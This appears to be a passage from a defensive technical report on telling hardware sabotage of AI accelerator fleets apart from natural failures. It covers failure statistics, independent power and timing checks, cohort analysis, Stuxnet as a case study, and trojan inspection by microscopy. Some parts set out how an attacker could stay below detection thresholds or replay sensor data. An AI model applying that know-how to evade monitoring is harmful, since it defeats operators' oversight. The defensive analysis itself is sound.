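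Google's newer figures count affected training steps instead of chips. While Gemini 2.5 was training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25 percent of steps were repeated and that 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, which works out to about one step in 6,700. Comparing this rate with "every week or two" doesn't show that chips have become worse, because one bad chip can spoil many steps and Google had also become better at noticing corruption.

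An error in training is easier to notice when it produces an invalid value, known as "not a number", because that value spreads through later calculations and soon stops the job. If the wrong value looks plausible, every other chip uses it and training appears to continue normally. Meta warns that such an error can take weeks or months to show.

Finding the chip responsible is slow. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped above ten million. Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that miscalculated only with certain types of data.

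Automatic detection still misses many corruptions. *TrainSDC* tested a detector by deliberately corrupting values in two small language models. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps and caught 71 percent of the corruptions in one model and 63 percent in the other. When the corruption affected only ten values at a time, it caught just over 40 percent in each. An operator's count of corruption events is therefore likely to be too low, especially for errors that affect few values.

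The count also depends on the test. Meta's check for its AMD servers compares results from all the GPUs in a server and flags the one that disagrees with every other. Zhang and colleagues report that it finds more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's own tool. An operator that switched from the vendor's tool to Meta's would therefore seem to have a much faultier fleet, even if the hardware hadn't changed, so each result should be recorded with the test's name and version.

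### Innocent causes that affect many chips at once

Sabotage of a fleet would be a common-cause failure, but most common-cause failures involve no attacker. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study by Cui and colleagues, none of them caused by GPU errors. The network caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and power fluctuations during a tornado one.

| Cause | Chips affected | Timing | Other signs |
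|---|---|---|---|
| Bad production lot | Chips from one lot, in any building and with any firmware | Over weeks or months, at similar ages | The same part fails each time, and chips from other lots keep working |
| Firmware or driver update | Machines that installed the new version | Soon after installation, or at the same uptime | Going back to the old version ends the fault, unless it has done physical damage |
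| Cooling fault | Machines in one rack, row or cooling loop | During heavy work or hot weather | Temperatures rise before clock speeds fall |
| Power event | Machines on one circuit | Within seconds | Other equipment on the circuit also fails or restarts |
| New training code | Machines running that job | From the first run of the new code | The same machines run other jobs normally |

The row on production lots is inferred from how factories work, because none of these fleet studies breaks down its failures by lot. The other rows have better support. Salpekar and colleagues found that a growing number of solid-state drive failures came from one firmware bug, which stopped the drives from writing any more data. In the Llama 3 run, midday heat changed the speed of the whole job by 1 to 2 percent each day. A daily pattern like that suggests the weather is the cause, but an operator who looked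 at only one afternoon could mistake it for mild throttling.

Large jobs can also cause power swings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when thousands of GPUs pause together to save their work or wait for data, a data centre's power use can change instantly by tens of megawatts. If machines fail just after such a swing, the operator should examine the power supply before the chips.

An investigator can use a match with the table to decide where to look, but a match does not rule out sabotage. A malicious payload in a firmware release would also affect exactly the machines that installed it, and failures from a payload that a factory added for a few weeks would cluster by production lot.

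### What to record for every chip

An operator can check these signatures only if it knows what the affected chips have in common and how they differ from the rest. It therefore needs the same records for healthy chips as for failed ones.

| Record | Details to keep | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Serial number, model, production lot, supplier, delivery date | A bad lot or a problem with one supplier |
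| Location | Building, rack, slot, power circuit and cooling loop, with dates | Cooling and power faults |
| Firmware and drivers | Every version on the chip, its links and the BMC, with installation times | A faulty update |
| Hours | Total powered-on time, and time since the last full reset | Wear, early defects and counters that overflow |
| Operating conditions | Temperature, clock speed, voltage and power | Overheating, weak power supply and throttling |
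| Errors | Corrected and uncorrected memory errors, link retries, driver error codes | Failing memory and links |
| Work | Jobs run, software version, time per training step | Slowdowns caused by the job |
| Tests | Speed and results on a fixed calculation, with the test's version | Lasting slowdown and silent corruption |
| Repairs | Symptoms, parts replaced, and whether a restart helped | Faults that keep returning |

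Some of these details are hard to get later. The operator may not be able to see a GPU's production lot, so it should ask for that information in the purchase contract. It should also file records under the GPU's serial number rather than the server's name, so that the history stays with the GPU when a technician moves it to another server.

Driver error codes are not enough on their own. Lablup points out that neither a PCIe connection that drops to a lower speed nor a failed network adapter produces one. It also searched 751 measurements for early signs of its ten GPU failures that did produce codes, and found no single measurement that stood out across the different types of failure. An operator that kept only temperature and error counts would have missed some of the warnings.

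Detailed records take little storage space. Twenty measurements from each of 20,000 accelerators every ten seconds come to about 28 gigabytes a day at eight bytes each, or 10 terabytes a year before compression. Averages take less space but can hide a fault that lasts only a few seconds, so the operator should keep the full readings for at least as long as a slow fault might take to appear.

The records also need protection, because an intruder who controls a server's BMC may be able to falsify its readings. The operator should copy them promptly to a separate system that the servers can add to but not edit. Power meters in the racks and thermometers in the room provide readings that do not pass through the BMC. If a server reports normal power while its rack meter shows a drop, either a sensor is faulty or someone has altered the data.

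## Testing whether a pattern of failures is natural

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was built to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in a way that looked like ordinary breakdown. A gas centrifuge's rotor spins at about 63,000 revolutions a minute, and Iran's model broke often without any interference. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) quotes officials who put normal breakage at up to 10 percent a year. That is close to the GPU failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run.

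*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control-room screens and automatic alarms received normal values. The second ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. It suspended the program that updated the speed reading instead of replaying recorded values, so any screen that displayed the speed would have kept showing the last normal value.

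Langner thinks the staff could have caught the second version of Stuxnet by ear if they had taken off their protective headsets, because at least 164 centrifuges changed speed together. The sound did not pass through the infected controllers. An operator who suspects an accelerator likewise needs checks that do not rely on its own reports: power meters outside the server, timing by a separate clock, and calculations with known answers. The operator can then divide the fleet into groups, look for simultaneous failures and slow changes, and weigh the possible explanations.

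### Measurements the chip cannot falsify

A GPU's built-in power reading can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the built-in readings against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the built-in sensor sampled power only 25 percent of the time. On an A100, the reported draw for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The readings also had an error of about 5 percent, or 35 watts on a GPU that draws 700. A small difference between the built-in reading and an external meter's is therefore not evidence of sabotage.

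A meter on a whole rack is independent of the chips but too coarse to show one slow GPU. If 32 GPUs draw 700 watts each and one of them drops by 70 watts, the rack's total falls by 0.3 percent. A probe on each GPU's power cable gives much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200 and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. They chose this method because software under someone else's control can forge or replay a GPU's telemetry. Their results barely changed when they kept only one sample in 256, so cheaper recording equipment might be enough.

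That experiment used a single GPU. The probe responds only to changes in current, so it would miss a payload that lowered power by a constant 5 percent, though an ordinary power meter could show the drop. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence cannot replace either instrument, because it collects the GPU's own readings.

Any monitor also needs a sound baseline, a record of how the machine behaves normally. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to detect work that departed from a baseline. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly when the baseline left out a normal activity such as idling, which made the mistake obvious, but it raised no alarm for unwanted activity that had been recorded in the baseline.

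Kimpson also gave the monitor work it should flag. A working monitor flagged all of it, while one with a badly set threshold flagged 0.17 percent. Another faulty monitor passed this check and still missed hidden activity. A fleet operator can run a similar check by deliberately lowering the clock on a few machines and seeing whether the alarm goes off. But if a payload was already slowing the chips when the operator recorded the baseline, nothing will seem to change afterwards. The operator then needs a comparison from outside the fleet, such as the vendor's published speed for the same task.

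Timing a task requires a clock that the chip does not control. A GPU whose clock runs 5 percent slow still takes the same number of clock cycles to finish a task, so its own cycle count looks normal. A separate machine can send the task and time the reply. If the task takes 60 seconds, a millisecond of network delay causes an error of less than 0.002 percent. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related method that times the GPU as it solves cryptographic puzzles. The solving time is evidence of whether the chip is busy with heavy work, and it does not rely on the vendor's telemetry.

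A known-answer test is a calculation whose correct result the operator already knows. Meta runs these tests with two tools. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, while Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work and covers the fleet in days. With a 60-day cycle, a chip that goes bad at a random time stays in use for an average of 30 days before its next test. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, checks software errors for suspicious patterns instead of running tests, and Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41 percent.

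Those tools look for faulty chips, but a trojan might stay dormant during a test it can detect. The operator can make tests harder to detect by rerunning pieces of real work at irregular times and comparing the results with those from a different chip design. Whole-number arithmetic is best for this because every correct chip gives exactly the same answer. With fractional numbers, two healthy chips can give slightly different answers if they add the numbers in a different order.

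### What ShadowScope can check

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks whether a GPU program is running as it should. The system records side-channel signals, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing and memory traffic, during trusted runs of the program. Small marker routines show where each part of a later run begins and ends, and the system compares each part with the matching recording. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

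They tested it against four attacks on two NVIDIA GPUs, the Tesla V100 and the GeForce RTX 4060:

| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms on normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overflowing a memory buffer to redirect the program | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

These are averages over several programs. The worst false-alarm rate was 25 percent, for a program whose parts finished so quickly that the system got too few readings from each. Even at 4 percent, an operator who checked each of 20,000 accelerators once a day would get 800 false alarms a day.

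The system slows programs down, but the researchers give an average figure only for ShadowScope+, a proposed version with checking circuits inside the GPU. In simulations of a small, old GPU design, ShadowScope+ slowed programs by 4.6 percent on average and 9.2 percent at worst. At the average slowdown, a fleet of 20,000 chips would lose the work of 920.

ShadowScope reads the GPU's own performance counters, which Almusaddar and colleagues assume nobody can tamper with. It could therefore help against an intruder who interferes with programs on a healthy chip. It is much weaker against a malicious chip, which could report false counts just as Stuxnet reported false pressure readings.

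### Dividing the fleet into cohorts

A cohort is a group of chips that share a feature, such as production lot, firmware version, building or age. If one cohort fails more often than the others, the shared feature may be the cause. At Natanz, for example, most of the visible trouble was in the plant's second centrifuge hall, or module, while the first ran relatively well.

Cohorts overlap, though, and a careless comparison can blame the wrong feature. Suppose chips in a cool building fail at 2 percent a quarter and chips in a hot building at 4 percent, whatever firmware they run. The operator has installed new firmware mostly in the hot building:

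| | Old firmware | New firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Cool building | 160 of 8,000 fail (2%) | 40 of 2,000 fail (2%) |
| Hot building | 80 of 2,000 fail (4%) | 320 of 8,000 fail (4%) |
| Both buildings | 240 of 10,000 fail (2.4%) | 360 of 10,000 fail (3.6%) |

The new firmware seems to raise failures by half, but within each building it makes no difference. The operator can avoid this mistake by installing updates on randomly chosen racks first and by spreading each production lot over several buildings. It should also choose which cohorts to compare before looking at the failures, because almost any handful of dead chips will have something in common.

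Location needs particular care because a GPU's position can affect its reliability. The best long records come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses failure times for more than 30,000 of Titan's GPUs, accounting for each cabinet's position in the machine's network and each GPU's position in its cabinet. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* links reliability to how well heat escaped, which varied with the cooling layout and the way the machine assigned jobs.

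*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) treats physical distance separately from network distance, because GPUs near each other in a room share heat, while neighbours in the network may be several cabinets apart. An operator should therefore compare chips at similar temperatures before concluding that one lot or firmware version is worse.

### Several failures in the same hour

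Suppose a fleet normally has 0.17 GPU failures an hour, as in the Llama 3 run, and five GPUs fail in one hour. If failures are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k failures when the average is λ:

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 0.17, the chances of five, six, seven and so on add up to 0.00000103, or about one in a million.

That is the chance for one particular hour. An operator watching all year would notice five failures in any of many 60-minute stretches. The fleet has about 1,490 failures a year, and each has a 0.003 percent chance of being followed by at least four more within the hour. Five failures would therefore fall within an hour by chance about once in 22 years, which is still rare enough to reject coincidence as the explanation.

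But chips in a data centre do not fail independently. If a failed power supply takes down a server with eight GPUs once a month, the fleet has eight simultaneous GPU failures twelve times a year with no attacker involved. The operator should count each server as one unit and recalculate. It should then check power and cooling first, because faults there are common, can stop many chips within minutes and usually leave records in the building's systems.

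*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues) examines a year of failures in Google's storage machines. It counts failures as a burst if each came within 120 seconds of the one before. About 37 percent of failures were part of a burst of two or more, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if failures were independent. Location explained much of this clustering. Only 3 percent of bursts involving ten or more machines had every machine in a different rack.

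They also devised a score for how concentrated a burst is, which counts the pairs of failed machines that share a rack. Five failures score ten if they are all in one rack and zero if they are all in different racks. In a fleet of 2,500 servers with four to a rack, five unconnected server failures would score at least one only 1.2 percent of the time, so even a score of one is a reason to inspect the rack. The same score works for machines that share a power circuit, cooling loop or network switch.

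The pace of a burst of failures is another clue to its cause. In the Google data, power cuts shut down many machines in quick succession, while planned restarts and upgrades shut down fewer, at even intervals. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) describes three mass outages on one computing cluster, two of them caused by power failures. It also warns that a statistical cluster of failures does not prove a common cause.

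If power, cooling and the network were all normal, the operator should look for other things the failed machines share. Suppose it restarts the fleet in 60 equal groups, one group a day, with each group scattered over all its buildings. The chance that five unconnected failures would fall in the same group is 1 in 60^4, or one in 13 million. If five failures do fall in one group, the likely cause is a counter that started at the last restart. Someone may have planted it, or it may be a bug like the one that hung NVIDIA's B300 systems.

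### A slow rise in failures

A gradual rise in failures is harder to tell from chance. For example, the annual failure rate in a cohort of 2,000 chips might rise from its normal 9 percent to 12 percent. If failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number of failures.

| Period | Expected at 9% | Observed at 12% | Standard deviation | Size of the rise |
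|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 45 | 60 | 6.7 | 2.2 standard deviations |
| One year | 180 | 240 | 13.4 | 4.5 standard deviations |

If the underlying failure rate had not changed, a quarter with 60 or more failures would still happen about once in 54 quarters, but a year with 240 or more would happen only about once in 86,000 years. Waiting makes a real increase easier to tell from chance because the extra failures grow in proportion to time, while chance variation grows only with the square root of time.

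These figures are correct only if the operator knows the normal failure rate exactly. If it estimated the rate at 9 percent from the same cohort's 180 failures the year before, that count was also subject to chance, and the rise is only 2.9 standard deviations. A larger comparison group removes most of this added uncertainty. If 18,000 similar chips elsewhere in the fleet had 1,620 failures in the same year, the rise is 4.2 standard deviations.

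An operator does not have to wait a full year before testing. Running-sum change detection, which engineers call CUSUM, adds up small excesses as they arrive. The cohort expects 15 failures a month at the normal rate and 20 at the higher one, so the operator picks a value halfway between, 17.5. Each month it updates the sum S with the number of failures x:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − 17.5)

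A normal month usually pulls the sum back towards zero, and a lasting rise pushes it up. With an alarm level of 15, a typical run might look like this:

| Month | Failures | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 22 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 23 | 18 (alarm) |

No single month here would justify an investigation, since 23 or more failures occur by chance in about 3 percent of months. With these settings, the alarm comes on average six or seven months after a real rise to 12 percent, and a cohort with no change triggers a false alarm only once in several decades. A lower alarm level would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. An attacker can delay the alarm by pausing occasionally, as *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out, though the pauses also reduce the damage.

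Testing many cohorts makes false alarms more likely. If an operator tests 100 cohorts every quarter and investigates each one that has at least 60 failures when 45 are expected, the chance of at least one false alarm per quarter is about 85 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If that overall chance is 5 percent, each of the 100 tests is allowed a chance of only 0.05 percent. A cohort with 45 expected failures must then have at least 70 to count as unusual. The quarterly count of 60 is not unusual by this stricter test, but the yearly count of 240 is, provided the normal failure rate is well known.

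A rise in failures that passes the test is probably real, but it may still have a natural cause. Titan's GPUs began to fail much more often in the second half of 2015, after years of service, and engineers traced the rise to temperature and age. The operator should therefore compare a suspect cohort with chips of the same age that have done similar work.

### Weighing sabotage against other causes

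Once an operator has ruled out chance, it still has to decide between sabotage and every innocent cause that could produce the same pattern. Suppose that one anomaly in 10,000 is sabotage, and that the evidence in hand is 100 times likelier under sabotage than under an innocent cause. Among 10,000 anomalies, the one case of sabotage then counts as much as 100 innocent cases, against 9,999 actual innocent ones:

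100 / (100 + 9,999) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent

Evidence can sound overwhelming and still raise the probability of sabotage only from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. Reaching even odds from 0.01 percent would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely under sabotage than under ordinary failure. Two findings that are each 100 times more likely under sabotage would be enough if they were independent. Five dead chips from the same rack count as little more than one finding, because their failures are not independent.

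The starting figure matters just as much, and one in 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows the real figure for accelerators. An operator with a determined enemy and a history of attacks might start from one in 100, and the same evidence would then make sabotage as likely as not.

The operator therefore needs findings that an innocent cause would seldom produce. Many of the most alarming patterns are poor evidence by this standard.

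| Finding | Innocent cause to rule out | Support for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Many chips fail in the same minute | Power, cooling, network or a bad update | Little, until the operator has checked these |
| Only chips with one firmware version fail | A bug in that version | Little, because a malicious version would look the same |
| Many chips report normal power while outside meters show a large drop | Faulty sensors or a monitoring bug | Considerable |
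| A varying series of old readings repeats exactly | Monitoring software that sent stored data twice | Strong |

The last row describes what the first version of Stuxnet did. Real readings fluctuate, so they almost never repeat exactly. If a reading can take 50 equally likely values, the chance that ten in a row match an earlier ten is about one in 10^17. A reading that freezes, as the rotor speed would have under the second version, is much weaker evidence of sabotage because ordinary sensors often get stuck.

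Albright and colleagues had little data when they weighed explanations in this way for the centrifuge failures at Natanz. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. At the normal breakage rate of 10 percent a year, about 220 should have broken in three months, so if Iran made the replacements within one quarter, breakage was four to five times the normal rate. The researchers considered a badly made batch, but this did not explain why the centrifuges had lasted so long before failing. Stuxnet's code also contained a motor frequency that matched Iran's centrifuges almost exactly.

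They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left the question open. Langner later noted that something else could still have caused the problems, since nobody had published how many controllers were infected. The strongest evidence of intent was in the code, and failure counts alone would not have provided it.

### Whether an attacker could imitate wear

A patient attacker might avoid all these tests by adding only a few failures at a time, so that they look like wear. This can work, but it limits how much damage the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker wants to keep a year's extra failures within two standard deviations of the normal number:

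| Chips the operator compares | Normal failures a year at 9% | Extra failures the attacker can hide | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 180 | 27 | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 1,800 | 85 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 190 | 0.2% |

In the cohort of 2,000, extending the campaign from one year to four only doubles the hidden total, to 54 chips, because the operator can test all four years together. For a state that wants to slow a rival's AI work, that is little to gain from years of preparation.

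Research on industrial control systems covers the same trade-off. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) explains that a detector limits what attackers can achieve while staying hidden, even when they know exactly how the system and its detector work. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) analyses how much an attacker can degrade a system at a given level of stealth. Neither paper deals with accelerators, but the reasoning applies to any fleet whose normal behaviour the operator knows well.

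That condition is the weak point, because if an operator knows its natural failure rate only to within 20 percent, an attacker can hide 360 extra failures a year in a fleet of 20,000, more than four times the figure in the table. Extra failures were easy to hide at Natanz because its centrifuges broke so often that staff were used to replacing them, and Iran kept many spares. Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives, and estimates that it delayed Iran by about two years, roughly as long as destroying every working centrifuge at once would have. If Stuxnet caused the loss of 1,000 centrifuges, the attackers did not even have to stay within normal breakage.

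Slight throttling is easier to detect than extra failures, because the operator can repeat a speed test many times. If the result varies by 1 percent from run to run, the average of 100 runs is accurate to about 0.1 percent, so a slowdown of 0.5 percent is five standard deviations. Changes in temperature and software limit this accuracy, so the operator has to hold both steady. If a payload had slowed the chips since delivery, the tests would show no change, but the buyer would have known the chips' real speed from the first day.

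Counting events offers much less protection against corrupted results, because one wrong number can do more harm than a thousand others. Google has reported silent data corruption every week or two without any attacker, so one extra case a year would never show up in that count. The attacker would still have trouble predicting what a single error does to a model in training. But to catch that error, an operator would have to repeat the affected step on a different chip design.

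## Investigating suspect machines and deciding what to do

Suppose the statistics lead an operator to suspect a cohort of 2,000 accelerators. The operator must find out why they fail and decide whether to keep using them in the meantime. It should try the simplest steps first, because most faults are simple. Wan and colleagues studied failures in 19 ByteDance training jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine that routine checks had flagged resolved 32.5 percent of the failures, retrying resolved 22.7 percent, and reverting to older code resolved 9.2 percent. Only 1.2 percent required engineers to replay the work.

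But ByteDance wanted to get its jobs running again, and a restart that fixes a fault also erases much of the evidence. An investigator has to save that evidence before restarting, even if the job stays down longer.

### Testing one explanation at a time

A restart wipes the chip's working memory, its uptime and any count held in ordinary circuitry. Before anyone cuts the power, the operator should record the uptime, copy the host, driver and BMC logs to another system, and save recent network traffic. ByteDance's software also records what each process was doing when a job hung. The logs may explain the failures immediately, for example if they show a power alarm or a new driver minutes beforehand, but an intruder in the BMC could have falsified them. One or two failed machines are worth leaving switched on but disconnected from the network, in case investigators later think of something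 else to check.

Next, technicians can swap the suspect chip with a healthy one from another server. If the fault moves with the chip, the original server, its cables and its power supply are probably not the cause. But the swap involves a restart, and reseating a chip can fix a bad contact. Altenbernd and colleagues note that intermittent faults may recur only at certain temperatures, workloads or power conditions, so a faulty chip can seem fixed in a cooler server.

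Reloading the firmware tests whether someone altered the copy on the machine. The operator should save the old copy first, ideally by reading the storage chip directly, since a compromised BMC could supply a clean file instead. If the fault disappears after the reload, the accompanying restart may have fixed it, so the operator should try a restart alone on a second failed machine. If the fault remains, the firmware could still be responsible, because the vendor's approved version may contain the bug or malicious code.

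Setting a machine's date back to before the failures began tests for a calendar trigger, and cutting its network connection tests for a command from outside. Either change can cause failures of its own. A wrong date invalidates security certificates, and a virtual GPU that cannot reach its licence server slows down after 20 minutes, so investigators should make the same changes to a healthy machine for comparison. Neither test helps if the payload has already done permanent damage.

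A replay reruns the failed job's code and data and compares the results with those from a healthy machine. The software has to perform every calculation in the same order, or harmless rounding differences will look like errors. Of the 15 faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied, three made no errors in the first experiment, though all three made some in the next one. If a replay misses one faulty machine in five, an operator who thought a machine was as likely to be faulty as not should still put the chance of a fault at 17 percent after one clean replay. Errors on other machines in the study came in bursts, and two machines had a high peak of errors in the first few steps. A trojan might stay dormant in a replay unless the date and uptime also match those of the failed job.

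ByteDance finds one bad machine among many by replaying a job twice on small groups. In an example with 24 machines, engineers split them into six groups of four for the first replay, then regroup them for the second so that no two machines share a group twice. One group fails in each replay, and machine 13 is the only machine in both. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usual for silent data corruption. If every group fails both times, the cause is something the machines have in common, such as the code, the data or the chip design.

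The last test before opening a suspect chip is to run the same work on an unused one from the same production lot, which the operator must have set aside at delivery. If the unused chip fails straight away, wear is not the cause. If it works, the cause could still be either wear or a hidden counter reaching its threshold, because neither would have affected an unused chip yet. Comparing the two chips' power draw might reveal extra circuitry, but only if there is a lot of it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the limit of such measurements at trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. In a chip with 100 million logic cells, a trojan would need at least 10,000 cells to be detected, and a counter needs far fewer.

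### The Atom C2000, a defect that looked like a timer

Intel's Atom C2000, a low-power server chip launched in 2013, failed in a way that looked much like the work of a planted timer. Cisco's *Clock Signal Component Issue* warned customers that some Cisco products could fail after about 18 months of operation, with failures rising noticeably from the third year. Only powered-on time counted, restarting made no difference, and there were no warning signs. Cisco refused to name the supplier of the faulty part, but two product descriptions in its field notice mention Rangeley, a code name for the C2000. A customer in the forum thread *Intel Atom C2xxx LPC failures* thought the problem sounded like "a simple counter" and asked whether it was planned obsolescence.

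The fault was in an output that supplies a clock signal to a slow connection for simple devices. Smith (2017) explains in *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required* that most manufacturers had attached the boot firmware's memory to this connection, so the machine could not start without the signal. Intel blamed "a degradation of a circuit element under high use conditions".

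| Observation | Would a timer in every chip explain it? | Would a circuit that wears out explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time in storage does not count | Yes | Yes |
| Restarting does not help | Yes, if the chip saves the count | Yes |
| Failures are spread over years of operation | Only if the limit differs from chip to chip | Yes |
| Many old units still work | Only if the limit differs from chip to chip | Yes |
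| A change to the circuit board prevents the failure | Probably not | Yes |

The first two observations had alarmed customers but did not help tell the explanations apart, while the others pointed to wear. ServeTheHome's *The Intel Atom C2000 Series Bug* reported no failures among 22 of its own machines, which were between 20 months and a little over three years old. An 18-month timer in every chip would have stopped all of them. Twenty-two machines are too few to show that the defect was rare, because a true failure rate of 13 percent would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. A hosting company with almost 68,000 servers also reported no high volume of failures.

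Those counts may be too low. A reader of ServeTheHome pointed out that a machine with a dead clock output can keep running, because it has already copied its boot firmware into memory, and will fail only at the next restart. Another reader described two switches that had run for five years and both failed at the same restart. Restarting a whole fleet to clear a suspected counter could turn a hidden defect like this into an outage, so an operator should restart a few machines first.

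The pattern across products also tied the fault to one circuit in one chip, whatever the brand or software. Cisco, Juniper, Synology and many others used the chip, but versions of one manufacturer's switches with an ARM processor instead did not have the problem. Smith notes that machines that kept their boot firmware elsewhere might also escape it. Intel had a board-level workaround and later released a revised chip, which ServeTheHome's *Intel Atom C2000 C0 Stepping Fixing the AVR54 Bug* identified as the permanent fix.

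This evidence is strong against a timer but weaker against deliberate weakening of the circuit, because the process trojan that Shiyanovskii and colleagues proposed in 2009 would also have looked like early wear. But nobody has reported any sign of tampering, the timing was too imprecise to be much use to an attacker, and Intel set aside money to cover the cost.

### Opening the chip

If a hidden circuit is still a serious possibility after the cheaper tests, a laboratory can photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design files. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips, each from a different generation of manufacturing. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to reach the lowest layer, which contains the logic cells, and photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared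 the images with the design to check whether each cell was of the expected type.

The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips. Instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one of them made ten changes to the design files for each chip, and the others searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

| Process | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
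|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. In the three it missed, the researcher had replaced a cell with one that looked similar. The team also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells.

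In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with improved software. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into a clean reference and compared the positions of the vias (tiny vertical connections). This method found all the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

Better software may not solve another problem. Some cells with opposite functions look the same in these pictures, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In a design for a small processor, swapping two cells gave every program the highest privileges. Nobody manufactured that processor. The trojan also had no trigger, so a test of the privilege checks would have exposed it. A designer can avoid the problem with little overhead by not using cells that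 have such a lookalike. Dorschel and colleagues also mention microscopy that reveals chemical differences in the silicon and might tell some pairs apart, but they expect it to be expensive over a whole chip.

Examining an accelerator would take far more work. The examined area of the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, while the largest accelerator chips cover about 800. At the same pace, one microscope would need almost three and a half years, and 20 microscopes about two months. At the same error rate, 100 million cells would produce about 25,000 false alarms for people to check. Specialised microscopes are faster, but an accelerator's features are much smaller than a 28-nanometre chip's. Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to large chips. That is plausible for a state or a large vendor, but their experiment did not test it.

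Inspection also destroys the chip. If every unit carries the trojan, inspecting one chip is enough, but if only 1 percent do, ten chips chosen at random have a 10 percent chance of including one with the trojan. The investigator should therefore send chips that failed for inspection, along with an unused one. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but so far they either require a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) or cannot resolve enough detail. Pictures of the lowest layer alone would presumably miss a change in the wiring above it, such as the swapped adder inputs that Heidary and Joardar simulated.

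All of this work depends on trustworthy design files, which vendors do not give to customers. An operator could compare two chips, but they will match if both have the trojan. In practice, the operator has to rely on the vendor or on a state laboratory that can obtain the files. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the 2023 study, so at least one state has an interest in the method. The vendor is the natural choice if the operator suspects the factory, but if it suspects the vendor, even an honest comparison proves little, because a trojan in the original design would be in both the chip and the files.

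### Quarantine, updates and whom to tell

These tests can take months, and the operator has to decide what to do with the 2,000 chips long before the results arrive. Leaving them idle for a week loses 336,000 chip-hours. If they stay in use and spoil a month of training on 8,192 chips, the loss is 5.9 million chip-hours. A week's quarantine is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such damage is above about 6 percent. This calculation is the same whether sabotage or a defect would cause the damage, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how likely sabotage is to make this decision.

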